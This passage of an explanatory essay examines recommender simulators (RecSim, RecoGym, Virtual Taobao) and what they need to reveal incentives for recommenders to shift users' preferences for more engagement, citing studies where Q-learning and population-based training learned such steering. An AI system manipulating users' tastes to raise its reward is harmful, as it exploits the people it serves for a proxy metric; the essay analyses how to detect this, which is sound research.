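# Recommender system simulators that model long-term user state, and whether they can reveal incentives to manipulate users

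## What a recommender simulator contains and when it can reveal manipulation

A recommender system is software that chooses a few videos, products or articles to show a particular user from a catalogue too large for anyone to look through. A recommender simulator replaces real users with artificial ones. The recommender shows some items, a program computes how the artificial user responds, and the cycle repeats as often as the researcher likes. Researchers can therefore train and compare recommendation rules without experimenting on people. According to the short history in *UserArena* (2026), early simulators represented users with adjustable parameters. In many recent ones, a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, simulates the user.

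Recommendations also influence the people who receive them. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, either because the catalogue holds more material for them or because a strong taste produces more engagement than a weak one. A recommender that is rewarded for long-term engagement can therefore gain by moving users towards such preferences. In a simulator, unlike in life, a researcher may be able to detect such a shift by reading a user's preferences before and after the recommendations. Whether this works depends on how the simulator's designers modelled the user.

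### Why logs are not enough

Commercial recommenders log what they show and how people respond. The easiest way to judge a new recommender would be to estimate from an old log how well it would have done, which researchers call off-policy evaluation. A policy is the rule a system uses to choose items based on what it knows about a user. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) calls the policy that served users while the log was collected the "logging policy" and the policy being evaluated the "target policy".

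The standard technique, inverse propensity scoring, reweights the log. If the old policy showed a film to a given type of user 10% of the time and the new policy would show it 50% of the time, each logged response to that film from these users counts five times. The estimate is the average over the log of r × π(y|x) / π₀(y|x), where x is what the system knew about the user, y is the item it showed, r is the reward that followed, π is the new policy and π₀ is the old one.

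The method fails for items the old policy never showed (π₀ = 0). *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) calls these gaps blind spots, and the estimator in effect assigns them a reward of zero. In the paper's example, rewards run from −1 to 0, so zero is the best possible reward. Even with unlimited data, a learner may then choose a policy worth −0.7 over one worth −0.1, provided the worse policy makes at least 60% of its choices in the blind spots.

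Such gaps are common in industry. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) notes that large systems often use deterministic policies, which always show the same list in the same circumstances. Its toy example has three items and so six possible orders. The old policy always shows one order, which the new policy would show only a tenth of the time, so the reweighted log carries no information about the other nine-tenths of what the new policy would do. Tanaka and colleagues recover part of the missing information from the randomness in users' clicks. Users shown the same list may click different items, so the ratio of click probabilities under the two policies can serve as the weight. This requires every relevant item to have had some chance of a click under the old policy, so it does not help with items that never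 appeared.

Both papers treat each visit as an independent draw from a fixed population, so they assume that what the recommender does today doesn't affect who comes tomorrow or what they will want. This assumption rules out induced preference shift, which is a change in a user's preferences caused by the recommender's choices. Studying that shift requires whole sequences of recommendations, and the weights multiply over a sequence. Sachdeva and colleagues mention that for learning methods of this type, the variance grows exponentially with the number of steps. For example, if the old policy showed a topic on one step in ten, independently each time, then five showings in a row would occur in one out of 100,000 five-step histories.

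The old policies were also mostly myopic, maximising only the immediate response. *RECSIM* (Ie, Hsu and colleagues, 2019), which introduced Google Research's simulation platform of the same name, warns that logs from such systems are unlikely to resemble the behaviour of a policy that aims at long-term engagement.

Logs also record users' behaviour but not their preferences, and more data would not fix this. In *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users*, Yao, Halpern and colleagues (2020) ask how anyone could tell whether a food recommender causes unhealthy eating or merely reflects what its users already wanted. The logs could be the same in either case.

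A live experiment would supply the missing responses, but it would mean trying possibly harmful policies on people. *Synthetic Data-Based Simulators for Recommender Systems* (2022), a survey, places simulators between the two, as a compromise in difficulty, control and closeness to reality. The loss of realism is serious. *RecSim* disclaims any attempt at a "perfect" simulator and does not expect anyone to deploy policies trained in it. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a roadmap for recommenders that act as agents, warns that a simulator can reward policies for exploiting its own artefacts, and *UserArena* adds that existing resources rarely test whether comparisons made in simulation match the results of live experiments. A simulator shows what a policy would do to users if they worked the way the simulator models them.

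### Once round the loop

The user state is everything about a simulated user that determines present and future behaviour. It usually includes an interest vector, which is a list of numbers representing how much the user likes each topic or item feature. It may also include the user's satisfaction with the service and how much time or patience the user has left. The recommender observes only part of this state, perhaps the user's age and click history. It must infer the rest, called the latent state, from the user's behaviour.

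At each step the recommender receives the observable part of the state and a set of candidate items, and returns a slate, the list of items shown to the user. A choice model then gives the probability of each response to that slate, and the simulator draws one. The choice model may use the whole user state, including its latent part. The response determines the reward, a number such as one point per click or per minute watched. Next a transition model updates the user state, changing the user's interest in the topic and satisfaction, and reducing the time budget by the length of the video. The user then either stays for another step or leaves. In RecSim, Ie and colleagues write this loop as a product of probabilities, with a factor for each stage. Many simulators stop when the user leaves and start again with a new one. Simulators that follow the same user across sessions also need a return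 time, the interval between the end of one session and the start of the next, and some measure of retention, the extent to which users come back.

Probably the most common choice model is the multinomial logit. Each item j on a slate of k items has a utility uⱼ for the user, typically computed by matching the user's interests against the item's features, and the probability of choosing it is

P(j) = exp(uⱼ) / [exp(u₀) + exp(u₁) + … + exp(uₖ)].

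The term u₀ is the utility of a null item, which *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) adds to every slate to represent choosing nothing. Only differences in utility affect the probabilities, so one can set u₀ to 0. Users then click a lone item with utility 0 half the time; a utility of about −0.85 gives a probability of 0.3, and about 1.39 gives 0.8. Adding an item to a slate lowers the click probabilities of the others. If the items with utilities 0 and −0.85 appear together, their probabilities fall to 0.41 and 0.18, with 0.41 left for choosing neither. A recommender can therefore change what people click by changing which items appear together, without any change in the people. The main alternative, the cascade model, assumes that the user reads down the list and stops at the first appealing item.

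Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives rewards and adjusts its policy to earn more of them. The problem is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Recommendation needs an extended version, the partially observable Markov decision process. As Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) define it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, this adds a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each state. In a recommender simulator, the state is the user state, the action is the slate, the transition probabilities are the transition model, and the observations are the information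 the recommender receives.

The learner searches for the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t. When γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, and the learned policy is myopic. When γ is close to 1, the learner produces a long-horizon policy, which is trained to maximise reward summed over many steps.

### Four changes behind one rise in clicks

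If users click a growing share of recommendations over a long simulation, their preferences may have changed. The recommender may have caused that change, or it may be exogenous drift, which would have happened whatever the recommender showed.

Satisfaction may also have risen while preferences stayed the same. A satisfied user may be more likely to click on anything, or may stay longer, without their relative preferences among topics changing.

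Recommendations can also change because the recommender's estimate of its users has improved, even though the users themselves have not changed. Yao and colleagues deliberately design their experiments this way. Their test users follow fixed rules throughout, while the recommender updates its internal representation of each user after every interaction. The recommendations still drift, sometimes a long way.

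Finally, the average may have risen because the mix of users changed. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, give the example of a news outlet whose inflammatory articles attract people with extreme views and put off moderates. If hit rate is the only measure, losing the moderates registers as an improvement. They distinguish this change in the user base (covariate shift) from change in what a given user wants (concept shift). They also note that a recommender can have an incentive to drive people away if some types of user are easier to predict than others.

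A click record mixes all of these together. To separate them, a simulator has to store each user's interests and satisfaction, the recommender's estimates, and a list of the users who have left. The researcher then has to examine each of these separately.

### A user with two topics

The smallest useful example has one user, two topics and one item shown per step. The user clicks items on topic A with probability 0.5 and items on topic B with probability 0.3. After seeing B five times, the user acquires a taste for it and clicks it with probability 0.8 from then on. The probability for A never changes. Each click earns one point.

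Over H steps, a recommender that always shows A has an expected total of 0.5H points. One that always shows B averages 0.3 points a step for the first five steps, while the user's taste is forming, and 0.8 a step afterwards, so its expected total for H ≥ 5 is 1.5 + 0.8(H − 5) = 0.8H − 2.5. It is one point behind after five steps and then gains 0.3 a step on the first recommender, so steering the user towards B gives the higher total when H is at least 9.

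| Steps (H) | Always A | Always B, taste grows | Always B, taste fixed at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 13.5 | 6.0 |

If the interaction never ends and rewards are discounted by a factor of γ per step, always showing A is worth 0.5/(1 − γ). Always showing B is worth (0.3 + 0.5γ⁵)/(1 − γ), because it earns 0.3 on every step and another 0.5 on every step after the fifth. Always showing B is worth more when γ⁵ exceeds 0.4, or when γ is above about 0.83.

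In the last column of the table, the user's taste does not change. B stays at 0.3, so showing it loses 0.2 at every step, and no horizon or discount factor can make it worthwhile. The B policy's whole advantage therefore comes from changing the user.

### What a test of manipulation needs

A manipulation incentive exists when a policy earns more reward by changing the user's preferences or other internal state than by serving them as they stand. For a simulator to produce such an incentive in a form that a recommender will act on, and to show the result, four conditions have to hold:

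1. Recommendations can move the user state.
2. Some state within reach pays more reward, by enough to cover the cost of getting there.
3. The learning process can find this and exploit it, whether by planning ahead or through repeated selection or retraining.
4. The simulator records the true preferences, and the researcher compares them with a baseline, so that the shift is seen.

The first three create the incentive and the fourth makes it visible. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if the behaviour would raise performance, *revealed* to a learner if that learner would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the learner does it.

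Simulators do not always let the user's state change. RecSim, for instance, permits a "vacuous" transition model under which the state stays fixed. Any recommender tested on such users will appear not to manipulate them, for the same reason that the B policy never wins in the last column of the table, so the result is no evidence that it would behave well elsewhere. It also matters which part of the state can change. If recommendations affect satisfaction but not interests, the simulator can help us study how recommenders exhaust or please people, but not how they change people's tastes.

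A recommender also has no incentive to shift a user's preferences if doing so doesn't increase its total reward. For example, if five showings raised the user's probability for B from 0.3 to only 0.45, the recommender could shift the user but would have no reason to. Short episodes can also remove the incentive, which is easier to overlook. A simulator with sessions of eight steps would show no incentive to steer the two-topic user, but with nine steps, steering becomes the better policy.

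Whether a simulator reveals manipulation also depends on the learner. A long-horizon policy can find the gain by planning, but a myopic policy with accurate estimates would never show B to the two-topic user, because 0.3 is less than 0.5. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) reports that Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action, learned to exploit its effect on users' content preferences in a simple simulation of media recommendation.

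Myopia is weaker protection than it looks, though. Suppose the myopic system shows B on one step in ten to keep its estimates current. After fifty steps, the user has seen B five times on average. Once the system is retrained on recent clicks, it estimates B's click rate at 0.8 and switches to B permanently, even though nobody planned the change.

Selection among several recommenders can do the same. Krueger and colleagues studied population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically overwrites the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest fifth. In the two-topic world, learners that happened to show B early would soon earn 0.8 a step while the others earned 0.5, and copying would spread that behavior. In their tests, simple myopic learners almost never pursued a delayed gain of this kind, but the same learners often did under population-based training with a large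 population, even though the performance measure was unchanged. They also caution that a learner may fail to pursue an incentive because of limited capacity, too little training or chance, so one training run without manipulation is weak evidence that the incentive is absent.

A simulator needs to record preferences separately from reward because the reward may not reflect changes in them. Carroll and colleagues note that engagement scores assign no value to preference change as such, so a system could completely overwrite someone's tastes and still score well if the person stayed engaged. A simulator that reported only total clicks would give the B policy 13.5 points over twenty steps and the A policy 10, making B look like the better recommender. *Autonomous Information Seeking* therefore recommends that simulations of long-term use report preference drift and retention alongside the usual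 scores.

Even a complete record must be compared with a baseline to show what the recommender caused. Suppose the user's probability for B climbs from 0.3 to 0.8 under the B policy. If the same user also reaches 0.8 when shown only A, the change is exogenous drift that the recommender did not cause. A comparison with initial preferences would miss this, which is one reason Carroll and colleagues also use a recommender that shows random slates as their baseline. A simulator suits such comparisons because it can run the same user twice.

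An experiment that meets all four conditions can show that a particular learning method will influence simulated users who can be influenced in a particular way. It does not show how far real users can be influenced, which requires other evidence. Krueger and colleagues stress that users change in their recommendation environment *by construction*, and Carroll and colleagues likewise chose a setting in which a reinforcement learner would act on its incentive.

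A shift in preferences need not harm anyone, either. The arithmetic is the same whether topic B is chamber music or betting tips. Thirty showings of B are worth 9 clicks by the user's initial tastes and 24 by their final tastes, compared with 15 for thirty showings of A. Nothing in the simulator determines which tastes should count. Krueger and colleagues say that the shifts an algorithm causes are not inherently bad, and they do not want to prevent people from changing their preferences because of good arguments or evidence. They would therefore often prefer a system with no incentive to change people over one with an incentive to keep them as they are. Carroll and colleagues do penalise departures from initial preferences, but they also worry that a recommender that scored well on that measure alone might actively prevent its users from developing new interests.

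## RecoGym: simulated browsing and advertising

RecoGym simulates people who browse an online shop and see its advertisements on other websites. *RecoGym* (Rohde, Bonner and colleagues, 2018) introduced it as an environment for reinforcement learning, because practitioners kept finding that recommenders which looked better on old data did no better with real customers. The simulated users' interests can change over time, but advertisements cannot influence them, so a recommender has nothing to gain from manipulating users. RecoGym is therefore useful for checking whether a test for manipulation gives false alarms, although its designers did not mention this use.

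### Browsing, advertisements and leaving

A simulated user is either looking at products in the shop, reading another website where the recommender can show an ad, or gone. Rohde and colleagues call activity in the shop *organic* and activity on other websites *bandit*, after the branch of machine learning in which a learner sees only the reward of the option it chose. The user moves between the three situations at random, with set probabilities, except that a click on an ad always leads back to the shop. The recommender picks one product per ad and gets one point per click, but nothing for sales. The designers assumed that a user who is back in the shop buys with a constant probability, so clicks can serve as a proxy for purchases.

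The RecoGym paper follows one simulated user, number 10, through six steps. The user views products 104, 52 and 71 in a shop, then goes to another website. There the recommender shows an ad for product 42, which the user ignores, and then one for product 52, which the user viewed earlier. The user clicks this ad and at the next step is back in the shop, viewing product 52. When a user leaves for good, the program creates a new one at random. Users never return on a later day, so RecoGym does not model return times and cannot measure retention.

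According to RecoGym's website, even very good recommenders can be expected to get click rates of only a few percent. Jeunen, Rohde and Vasile (2019), in *On the Value of Bandit Feedback for Offline Recommender System Evaluation*, generated a log of 2,000 users with about 40,000 product views and 160,000 ads, or about 20 views and 80 ads per user. At a 2% click rate, a user shown 80 ads would click on fewer than two of them on average.

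### From interests to views and clicks

Each user has an interest vector ω, which the recommender never sees. Each product has two vectors of the same length as ω, ψ for browsing and β for ads. The products a user views in the shop follow the multinomial logit, with no null item. The utility of product p is ψₚ·ω + ρₚ. Here ρₚ is the product's general popularity, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The probability that the user clicks an ad for product a is f(βₐ·ω + mₐ), where mₐ is the ad's general appeal. The function f is increasing and turns any number into a probability, as the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) does, for example.

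Suppose a user likes running (1.0) and mildly dislikes cooking (−0.5), and a shop sells three equally popular products. Running shoes have the browsing vector (2, 0), a sports watch (1, 0) and a frying pan (0, 2). Their utilities for her are 2, 1 and −1, so 71% of her views go to the shoes, 26% to the watch and 3.5% to the pan. Suppose also that in ads the watch has the vector (2, 0) and the shoes (1, 0), with m = −5 for both. She then clicks on 4.7% of ads for the watch and 1.8% of ads for the shoes. A recommender trained only on her browsing would advertise the shoes and get less than half the clicks it would get from advertising the watch.

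A setting called "flips" controls how far ad clicks differ from browsing. The organisers of the RecoGym Challenge, a competition that used the simulator, set it to the maximum.

### What browsing logs fail to predict

Rohde and colleagues wanted researchers to study how a recommender should combine browsing records with records of ads and clicks. They describe three learners. The first uses only browsing data and picks the right ads as long as products rank the same way in browsing and in clicks. If the rankings differ, more ad data cannot help, because this learner doesn't use them. The second learns only from ads and clicks, which measure the right outcome but are scarce. The third combines both records and should do best until ad data become very plentiful. The paper's performance curves are sketches of what the designers expected, so they are hypotheses to test in the simulator.

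Jeunen and colleagues ran such a test. They trained six simple recommenders on the browsing part of their log and evaluated them on 5,000 new users in three ways. The first was the usual offline test, which hides a product from each browsing history and checks whether the recommender's first choice is the hidden product. The second estimated click rates from logged ads by inverse propensity scoring, with weights capped at 15. The third ran each recommender on simulated users and counted the clicks, which gives the right answer by definition.

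The hidden-product test was badly wrong about both the recommenders' click rates and their ranking. The reweighted estimates had wide ranges, but these almost always contained the true click rate, and sorting the recommenders by the top of their ranges reproduced the true order. In a later run of the same code, a recommender that copies similar users guessed the hidden product 8.2% of the time, and one that looks for similar products guessed it 7.7% of the time. Their estimated click rates were 1.7% (range about 1.1 to 2.3%) and 1.8% (about 1.2 to 2.3%). Those ranges overlap too much to show which recommender is better, but the hit rates clearly don't predict how often people click.

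Reweighting failed for one of the six recommenders, which chose products at random. The logged ads came from a policy that favoured products the user had already viewed, so the log contained very few of the ads a random recommender would show.

The problem gets much worse with larger catalogues. *Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems* (Aouali, Benhalloum and colleagues, 2021) gives a hypothetical example with about a million products, a thousand types of user and a billion logged ads. The old policy shows its favourite product 99% of the time and spreads the remaining 1% over all the others. Each type of user then accounts for a million ads, of which 10,000 are spread over a million products, so hardly any of these products appears more than once. If 1% of these 10,000 ads get a click, about a hundred products will have been shown once and clicked once. Each such click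 has a weight of 100 million, which, divided by a million ads, gives an estimated click rate of 10,000%. Capping the weights removes this impossible estimate, but the choice of cap then determines whether a product shown once and clicked once looks better than the current favourite.

Aouali and colleagues conclude that simulation is the better test, even though simulated users differ from real ones. Several of them worked at Criteo, the advertising company where RecoGym originated. The more modest of the two uses they propose is to test a learning method in many simulated worlds and, if it performs adequately, train it from scratch on real logs. Customers never encounter the policy it learned in simulation.

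### Drift that no advertisement can alter

Researchers who worked with RecoGym seem to disagree about whether its users change. Jeunen and colleagues write that it simulates interests changing over time. In *From Clicks to Conversions*, Chagniot, Vasile and Rohde (2020) write that the user state is constant in the standard version, and Ie and colleagues also write that RecoGym does not allow user state transitions. Rohde and Vasile co-wrote the first two of these papers, so they almost certainly knew how the program worked.

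The code favours Jeunen and colleagues, since it has a setting, sigma_omega, for the size of the random steps that the interest vector takes. The other statements make sense as claims about the recommender's influence. The organisers of the RecoGym Challenge told entrants that a user has a latent interest and "you must discover it, you cannot change it." In symbols, the rule for interests is

ωₜ₊₁ = ωₜ + random noise,

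and the ad shown at step t appears nowhere in it. If each step has a standard deviation of 0.05, then after twenty steps a typical interest has moved by about 0.22, compared with an initial spread between users of 1. This is exogenous drift. For induced preference shift, the right-hand side would have to include the ad or the user's response to it. Ie and colleagues are therefore right that RecoGym has no transition model in which recommendations change tastes, but it would be wrong to infer that its users stand still.

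The difference affects what a recommender should do, and total reward can hide it. Recall the user who clicks on topic A half the time and on topic B 30% of the time, until B rises to 80% after five showings. Compare her with a user whose taste for B makes the same jump after five steps whatever she sees. (RecoGym's drift has no preferred direction, so this second user is tidier than a real RecoGym user.) The expected clicks over twenty steps are:

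| Policy | Taste for B grows only if B is shown | Taste for B grows by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Always B | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| A for five steps, then B | 12.0 | 14.5 |

Always showing B earns 13.5 from either user and produces similar click records. The two users differ only in the last row. If the taste grows by itself, the recommender does best to serve A until the change comes, but if showing B causes the growth, it does better to start showing B at once because waiting loses clicks.

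Ads have one indirect effect on RecoGym users. A click sends the user back to the shop, so users browse more when a recommender gets more clicks. If interests drift during browsing, these users' interests will have drifted further by the time they leave, though in no particular direction.

Ad fatigue would be a more serious exception. The 2018 paper lists a setting for how strongly past exposure to ads affects the click rate, and if users tired of ads, a recommender would have an incentive to rotate its ads. However, Chagniot and colleagues say the earlier RecoGym assumes that responses do not depend on past recommendations, and the argument below relies on that assumption.

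### Why planning ahead does not lead to steering

Suppose the user clicks on a given ad with probability p. A click earns one point and returns her to the shop, after which the recommender can expect a further V₁ points from her. If she doesn't click, it can expect V₀. With a discount factor γ, showing the ad is worth

p(1 + γV₁) + (1 − p)γV₀ = γV₀ + p[1 + γ(V₁ − V₀)].

Ads in RecoGym can't change tastes, so V₁ and V₀ don't depend on which ad the recommender has shown, and the choice of ad matters only through p. The bracket is positive, at least when drift is slow enough to ignore, because the best outcome after a missed click is a later click and the same return to the shop. The best ad is therefore the one with the highest chance of a click now, whatever the value of γ. Given the user's interests, a long-horizon policy would choose the same ads as a myopic one.

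Real learners don't know the user's interests, which gives a long-horizon policy one legitimate advantage. It may show an ad with a slightly lower expected click rate to learn something about the user that helps it choose later ads. A long-horizon policy could therefore outscore a myopic one without any manipulation, so a higher score from planning ahead is not by itself a sign of steering, in RecoGym or elsewhere.

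### RecoGym as a control

RecoGym fails the first of the four conditions for revealing a manipulation incentive because recommendations cannot change users' interests. It also fails the second because, although some interest vectors produce more clicks than others, the recommender cannot bring them about. No learner, however capable, could therefore find a way to gain clicks by changing interests. Most RecoGym agents would be poorly suited to finding one anyway, because they learn from another policy's log and then act without learning further. A researcher can still meet the fourth condition, but would have to record the interest vector from inside the program because it is not among the outputs that Rohde and colleagues list for each step.

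Every recommender should pass a manipulation test in RecoGym, so only a failure would be informative. Apart from chance, a failure could only come from an error in the test. The test might compare final interests with initial ones and wrongly attribute drift to the recommender, or it might measure the recommender's changing estimate of the user instead of ω. Comparing users when they leave may also mislead researchers, because a recommender that gets more clicks gives its users' interests more time to drift.

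Using the same random seed is not enough to compare the same user under two recommenders if the program takes all its random numbers from one sequence. Once the user clicks in one run but not in the other, the two runs use different random numbers for the same steps, and her interests drift differently. The researcher then has to average over many users or give drift its own sequence of random numbers.

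A control of this kind catches false alarms but cannot show that a test would detect real steering. For that, a researcher needs users whom ads can change, and Chagniot and colleagues built some. They gave each user a second hidden vector, δ, which starts out equal to ω and determines purchases. Each product gets a matching vector Λ. The chance of a sale rises with δ·Λ, and after every click on an ad for product a, δ becomes

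(1 − κ)δ + κΛₐ,

where κ is a number between 0 and 1. An ad that the user ignores has no effect. Chagniot and colleagues introduced this to study which ads deserve credit for a sale, and they treat the change in the user as the ordinary way that advertising works.

The same rule can create a manipulation incentive if the recommender is paid for sales. Suppose product A has the vector (1, 0), product B has (0, 2), and the user starts at (1, 0), so her sales score is 1 for A and 0 for B. With κ = 0.2, two clicks on ads for B move her to (0.64, 0.72). Her score for A falls to 0.64, while her score for B rises to 1.44, above her initial score for A. Over a long enough horizon, the recommender can therefore earn more by moving her away from what she first wanted and toward products with longer vectors. If ω stays fixed, the gap between δ and ω measures how far the ads have moved her. Setting κ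 to 0 stops ads from changing δ, so a researcher can run the same manipulation test on users who can be steered and on users who cannot.

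## Virtual Taobao: simulated shoppers learned from logs

Rohde and colleagues wrote the rules for RecoGym's users by hand. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Virtual-Taobao*, instead trained neural networks to imitate shoppers on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, using about 400 million records. They wanted to improve the site's product search by reinforcement learning. Virtual Taobao can't show whether a recommender could change real shoppers, because its simulated shoppers have no way to store a change in taste.

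### A simulated visit

A visit begins when a customer enters a search request. The search engine sets a weight for each product attribute, such as price or sales volume. It scores every matching product by multiplying attributes by weights and adding the results, then shows the highest-scoring products first. The customer then buys something, turns the page or leaves. In the paper, the engine's reward is one point for a purchase and zero otherwise. The released simulator, VirtualTaobao, has 27 product attributes and ten products per page, and it counts clicks instead of purchases.

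Shi and colleagues write the customer's state as ⟨s, a, n⟩, where s holds the customer's features and request, a is the engine's list of weights, and n is the page number. A neural network turns this state into probabilities for the three responses. The network receives the weights but not the products, so a simulated customer responds to how the engine ranks shoes without seeing any particular pair.

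The response determines what happens next:

- If the customer buys, the visit ends.
- If the customer turns the page, the state becomes ⟨s, a, n + 1⟩, unless that exceeds the maximum number of pages, in which case the visit ends.
- If the customer leaves, the simulator draws a new customer, the engine chooses new weights, and n returns to 0.

The features, request and weights therefore carry over from one page to the next, and only the page number changes.

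### GAN-SD: generating the customers

To supply customers, Shi and colleagues adapted the generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks with opposed objectives. The generator G turns random numbers z into an artificial customer G(z), and the discriminator D estimates the probability that a given customer is real. Training adjusts D to maximise

E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

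where x is a customer from the logs and E denotes an average. The first term rises when D gives real customers high probabilities, and the second rises when it gives artificial customers low ones.

Ordinary GANs tended to produce the commonest kinds of customer too often. The modified version, GAN for Simulating Distributions (GAN-SD), therefore trains the generator to maximise

E[D(G(z)) + α·H(V(G(z))) − β·KL(V(G(z)) ‖ V(x))].

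The first term rewards the generator for customers that pass as real. V is the customer's type. H is entropy, which is higher when the generated customers are spread more evenly across types. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the generated types occur in the same proportions as the logged ones and grows as the proportions move further apart. The weights α and β on the last two terms were both 1 in the experiments.

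Suppose real customers come in three types, with shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. A generator that produced shares of 90%, 10% and 0% would have an entropy of 0.33 and a divergence of 0.26, for a net score (entropy minus divergence) of 0.07. Matching the real shares would score 0.90. The highest score on these two terms is 0.99, for shares of about 47%, 33% and 19%. The entropy term therefore pushes the generator to produce too many rare customers unless the discriminator corrects for it.

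### MAIL: learning how customers behave

The simplest way to imitate customers is behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict each logged response from the state that preceded it. Small errors then compound, because each can lead to states that are rare in the logs. The simulator also has to work with search engines that are absent from the logs. Shi and colleagues therefore trained an imitation search engine alongside the imitation customers, a method they call multi-agent adversarial imitation learning (MAIL).

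In each round, GAN-SD supplies customers, the imitation engine chooses weights for them, and the customer network responds until the visit ends. A third network, R, then learns to distinguish simulated behaviour from logged behaviour by maximising

E_logged[log R(sᶜ, aᶜ)] + E_simulated[log(1 − R(sᶜ, aᶜ))],

where sᶜ is the customer's state ⟨s, a, n⟩ and aᶜ is the response. R approaches 1 for behaviour that looks real and 0 for behaviour that looks simulated. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the customer network and the imitation engine together to maximise the expected total of R over a simulated visit. The two can share one objective because the engine's weights depend only on s, so the pair amounts to a single rule that turns s and n into a response.

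R, the simulated customer's reward, measures realism rather than satisfaction. A simulated customer who leaves without buying earns a high reward if real customers in that state usually leave. After training, the researchers keep the customer network and connect it to whichever search policy they want to test.

### How closely it matched the real site

Shi and colleagues collected logs by running a random search policy for some of Taobao's customers. They then generated a million customers and compared them with real ones by search category, purchasing power and a "high level" label. The proportion of customers in each group was similar, and so was each group's purchase rate, measured as the share of pages on which the customer bought something.

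Purchase rates on Taobao also vary over the day. To test whether the simulator could reproduce this, the researchers split one day's logs into twelve consecutive parts and trained a separate simulator on each. The simulated rates followed the real trend. This shows that the method can be refitted to different hours, but it doesn't show that customers change within any one simulator.

Another test compared MAIL with behaviour cloning. The researchers trained a search policy in a simulator built from one day's data, then ran it in simulators built from data collected a day, a week and a month later. The policy's advantage over random search shrank faster in simulators built by behaviour cloning, and after a month it did worse than random search there. Training and testing both took place in simulation, so the result concerns how well the simulators agree with one another.

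A powerful learner could also score well in Virtual Taobao and badly on the real site. The simulator was most accurate for policies close to the logged one, and most logged weight vectors were short. The researchers therefore penalised long vectors by dividing the reward by 1 + ρ·max(‖a‖ − μ, 0), where ‖a‖ is the length of the weight vector, μ is the length allowed without penalty (0.01), and ρ is the strength of the penalty (1). A vector of length 0.51 thus loses a third of its reward. On the real site, policies trained with this penalty always led to more sales than policies trained without it. The safeguard is crude because a short vector can still favour a combination of attributes that the logs never contained.

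The main live test compared the constrained policy with two supervised baselines learned directly from the logs. One copied the weights that had preceded purchases. The other also moved away from weights that had not led to a purchase and slightly penalized large weights. Taobao could compare only two policies at a time, so the researchers tested their policy against each baseline separately. Customers bought something on 9.6% of pages under the first baseline, 9.8% under the second and 10.1% under the policy from Virtual Taobao. That policy also had higher turnover and sales volume than either baseline.

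That is good evidence that the simulator helped improve search, but weaker evidence that planning ahead helped, because neither baseline tried to find better weights than the logged ones. A myopic policy trained in the same simulator would have been a more informative comparison. None of the tests measured whether search results change what customers want.

### Whether preferences can change

In the paper's model, the engine cannot alter s, so a customer's stored preferences stay fixed during a visit. The customer's behavior can still depend on earlier pages, because the weights a also stay fixed as the customer turns pages, so a and the page number n together record what the customer has been shown. The network could learn that customers who have seen four pages ranked in a certain way buy more on the fifth. This might reflect a growing taste, but it might also mean that only keen shoppers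 reach page five. The simulator stores nothing that would distinguish these explanations, and any such effect disappears when the visit ends.

Preferences also cannot change between visits, because a customer who leaves never returns. The engine does not influence which customers GAN-SD generates next. Virtual Taobao therefore has no return time and cannot measure retention.

The engine does have one reason to plan ahead. Suppose one set of weights leads 10% of customers to buy and 40% to turn the page, while another leads 9% to buy and 70% to turn the page. If these rates hold for two pages, the first set yields 0.14 purchases per visit and the second 0.153. A long-horizon policy would choose the second set and a myopic policy the first. The extra purchases come from keeping customers browsing, without changing what they like.

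Even this incentive may be missing from the released simulator. *CIRS* (2022), which proposes a recommender designed to avoid showing people too much of the same thing, reports that VirtualTaobao predicts the length of a visit in advance. The paper had to add its own rule to make bored customers leave.

In the released version, each customer has 88 binary features that stay fixed and three numbers that change during a visit. The paper's model lacks these changing numbers. The project's documentation doesn't explain what they represent or what changes them, and later descriptions conflict. *Plug-and-Play Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Policy Synthesis for Deep Reinforcement Learning based Recommendation* (2022) describes them as changing interests. *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2020), a student project report, claims that the recommender's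 actions don't affect what the user does next. Neither offers a test. The numbers could be counts of pages or clicks, in which case they would change without representing interests.

A researcher could test whether the released customers' preferences change by running the same customer twice with the same random numbers, using different weights on the first page and identical weights on the second. If the customer's second-page responses are the same whatever the first-page weights, the first page had no lasting influence. If they differ, the researcher would still have to show that the customer's taste changed, rather than, say, that the customer was fatigued. Without evidence of a change in taste, there is no good reason to treat the released customers' preferences as changeable.

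### The limit on learned influence

Every simulator learned from logs has a version of this problem, because it can model only the influence on users that its inputs, its architecture and the logged policies allow it to learn.

Consider again the user whose taste for topic B jumps after five showings. A model whose inputs leave out earlier showings cannot represent the jump, and will predict some average of the click rates before and after it, however much data it has. *CIRS* makes a similar point about boredom. In a week of logs from the video app Kuaishou, covering 34 million views, people watched a smaller share of a video if they had recently seen many others with the same tag. A model that predicts satisfaction from the features of the user and the video alone will miss this. (Part of the pattern may have another cause, since people who skip quickly also get through more videos in an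 hour.)

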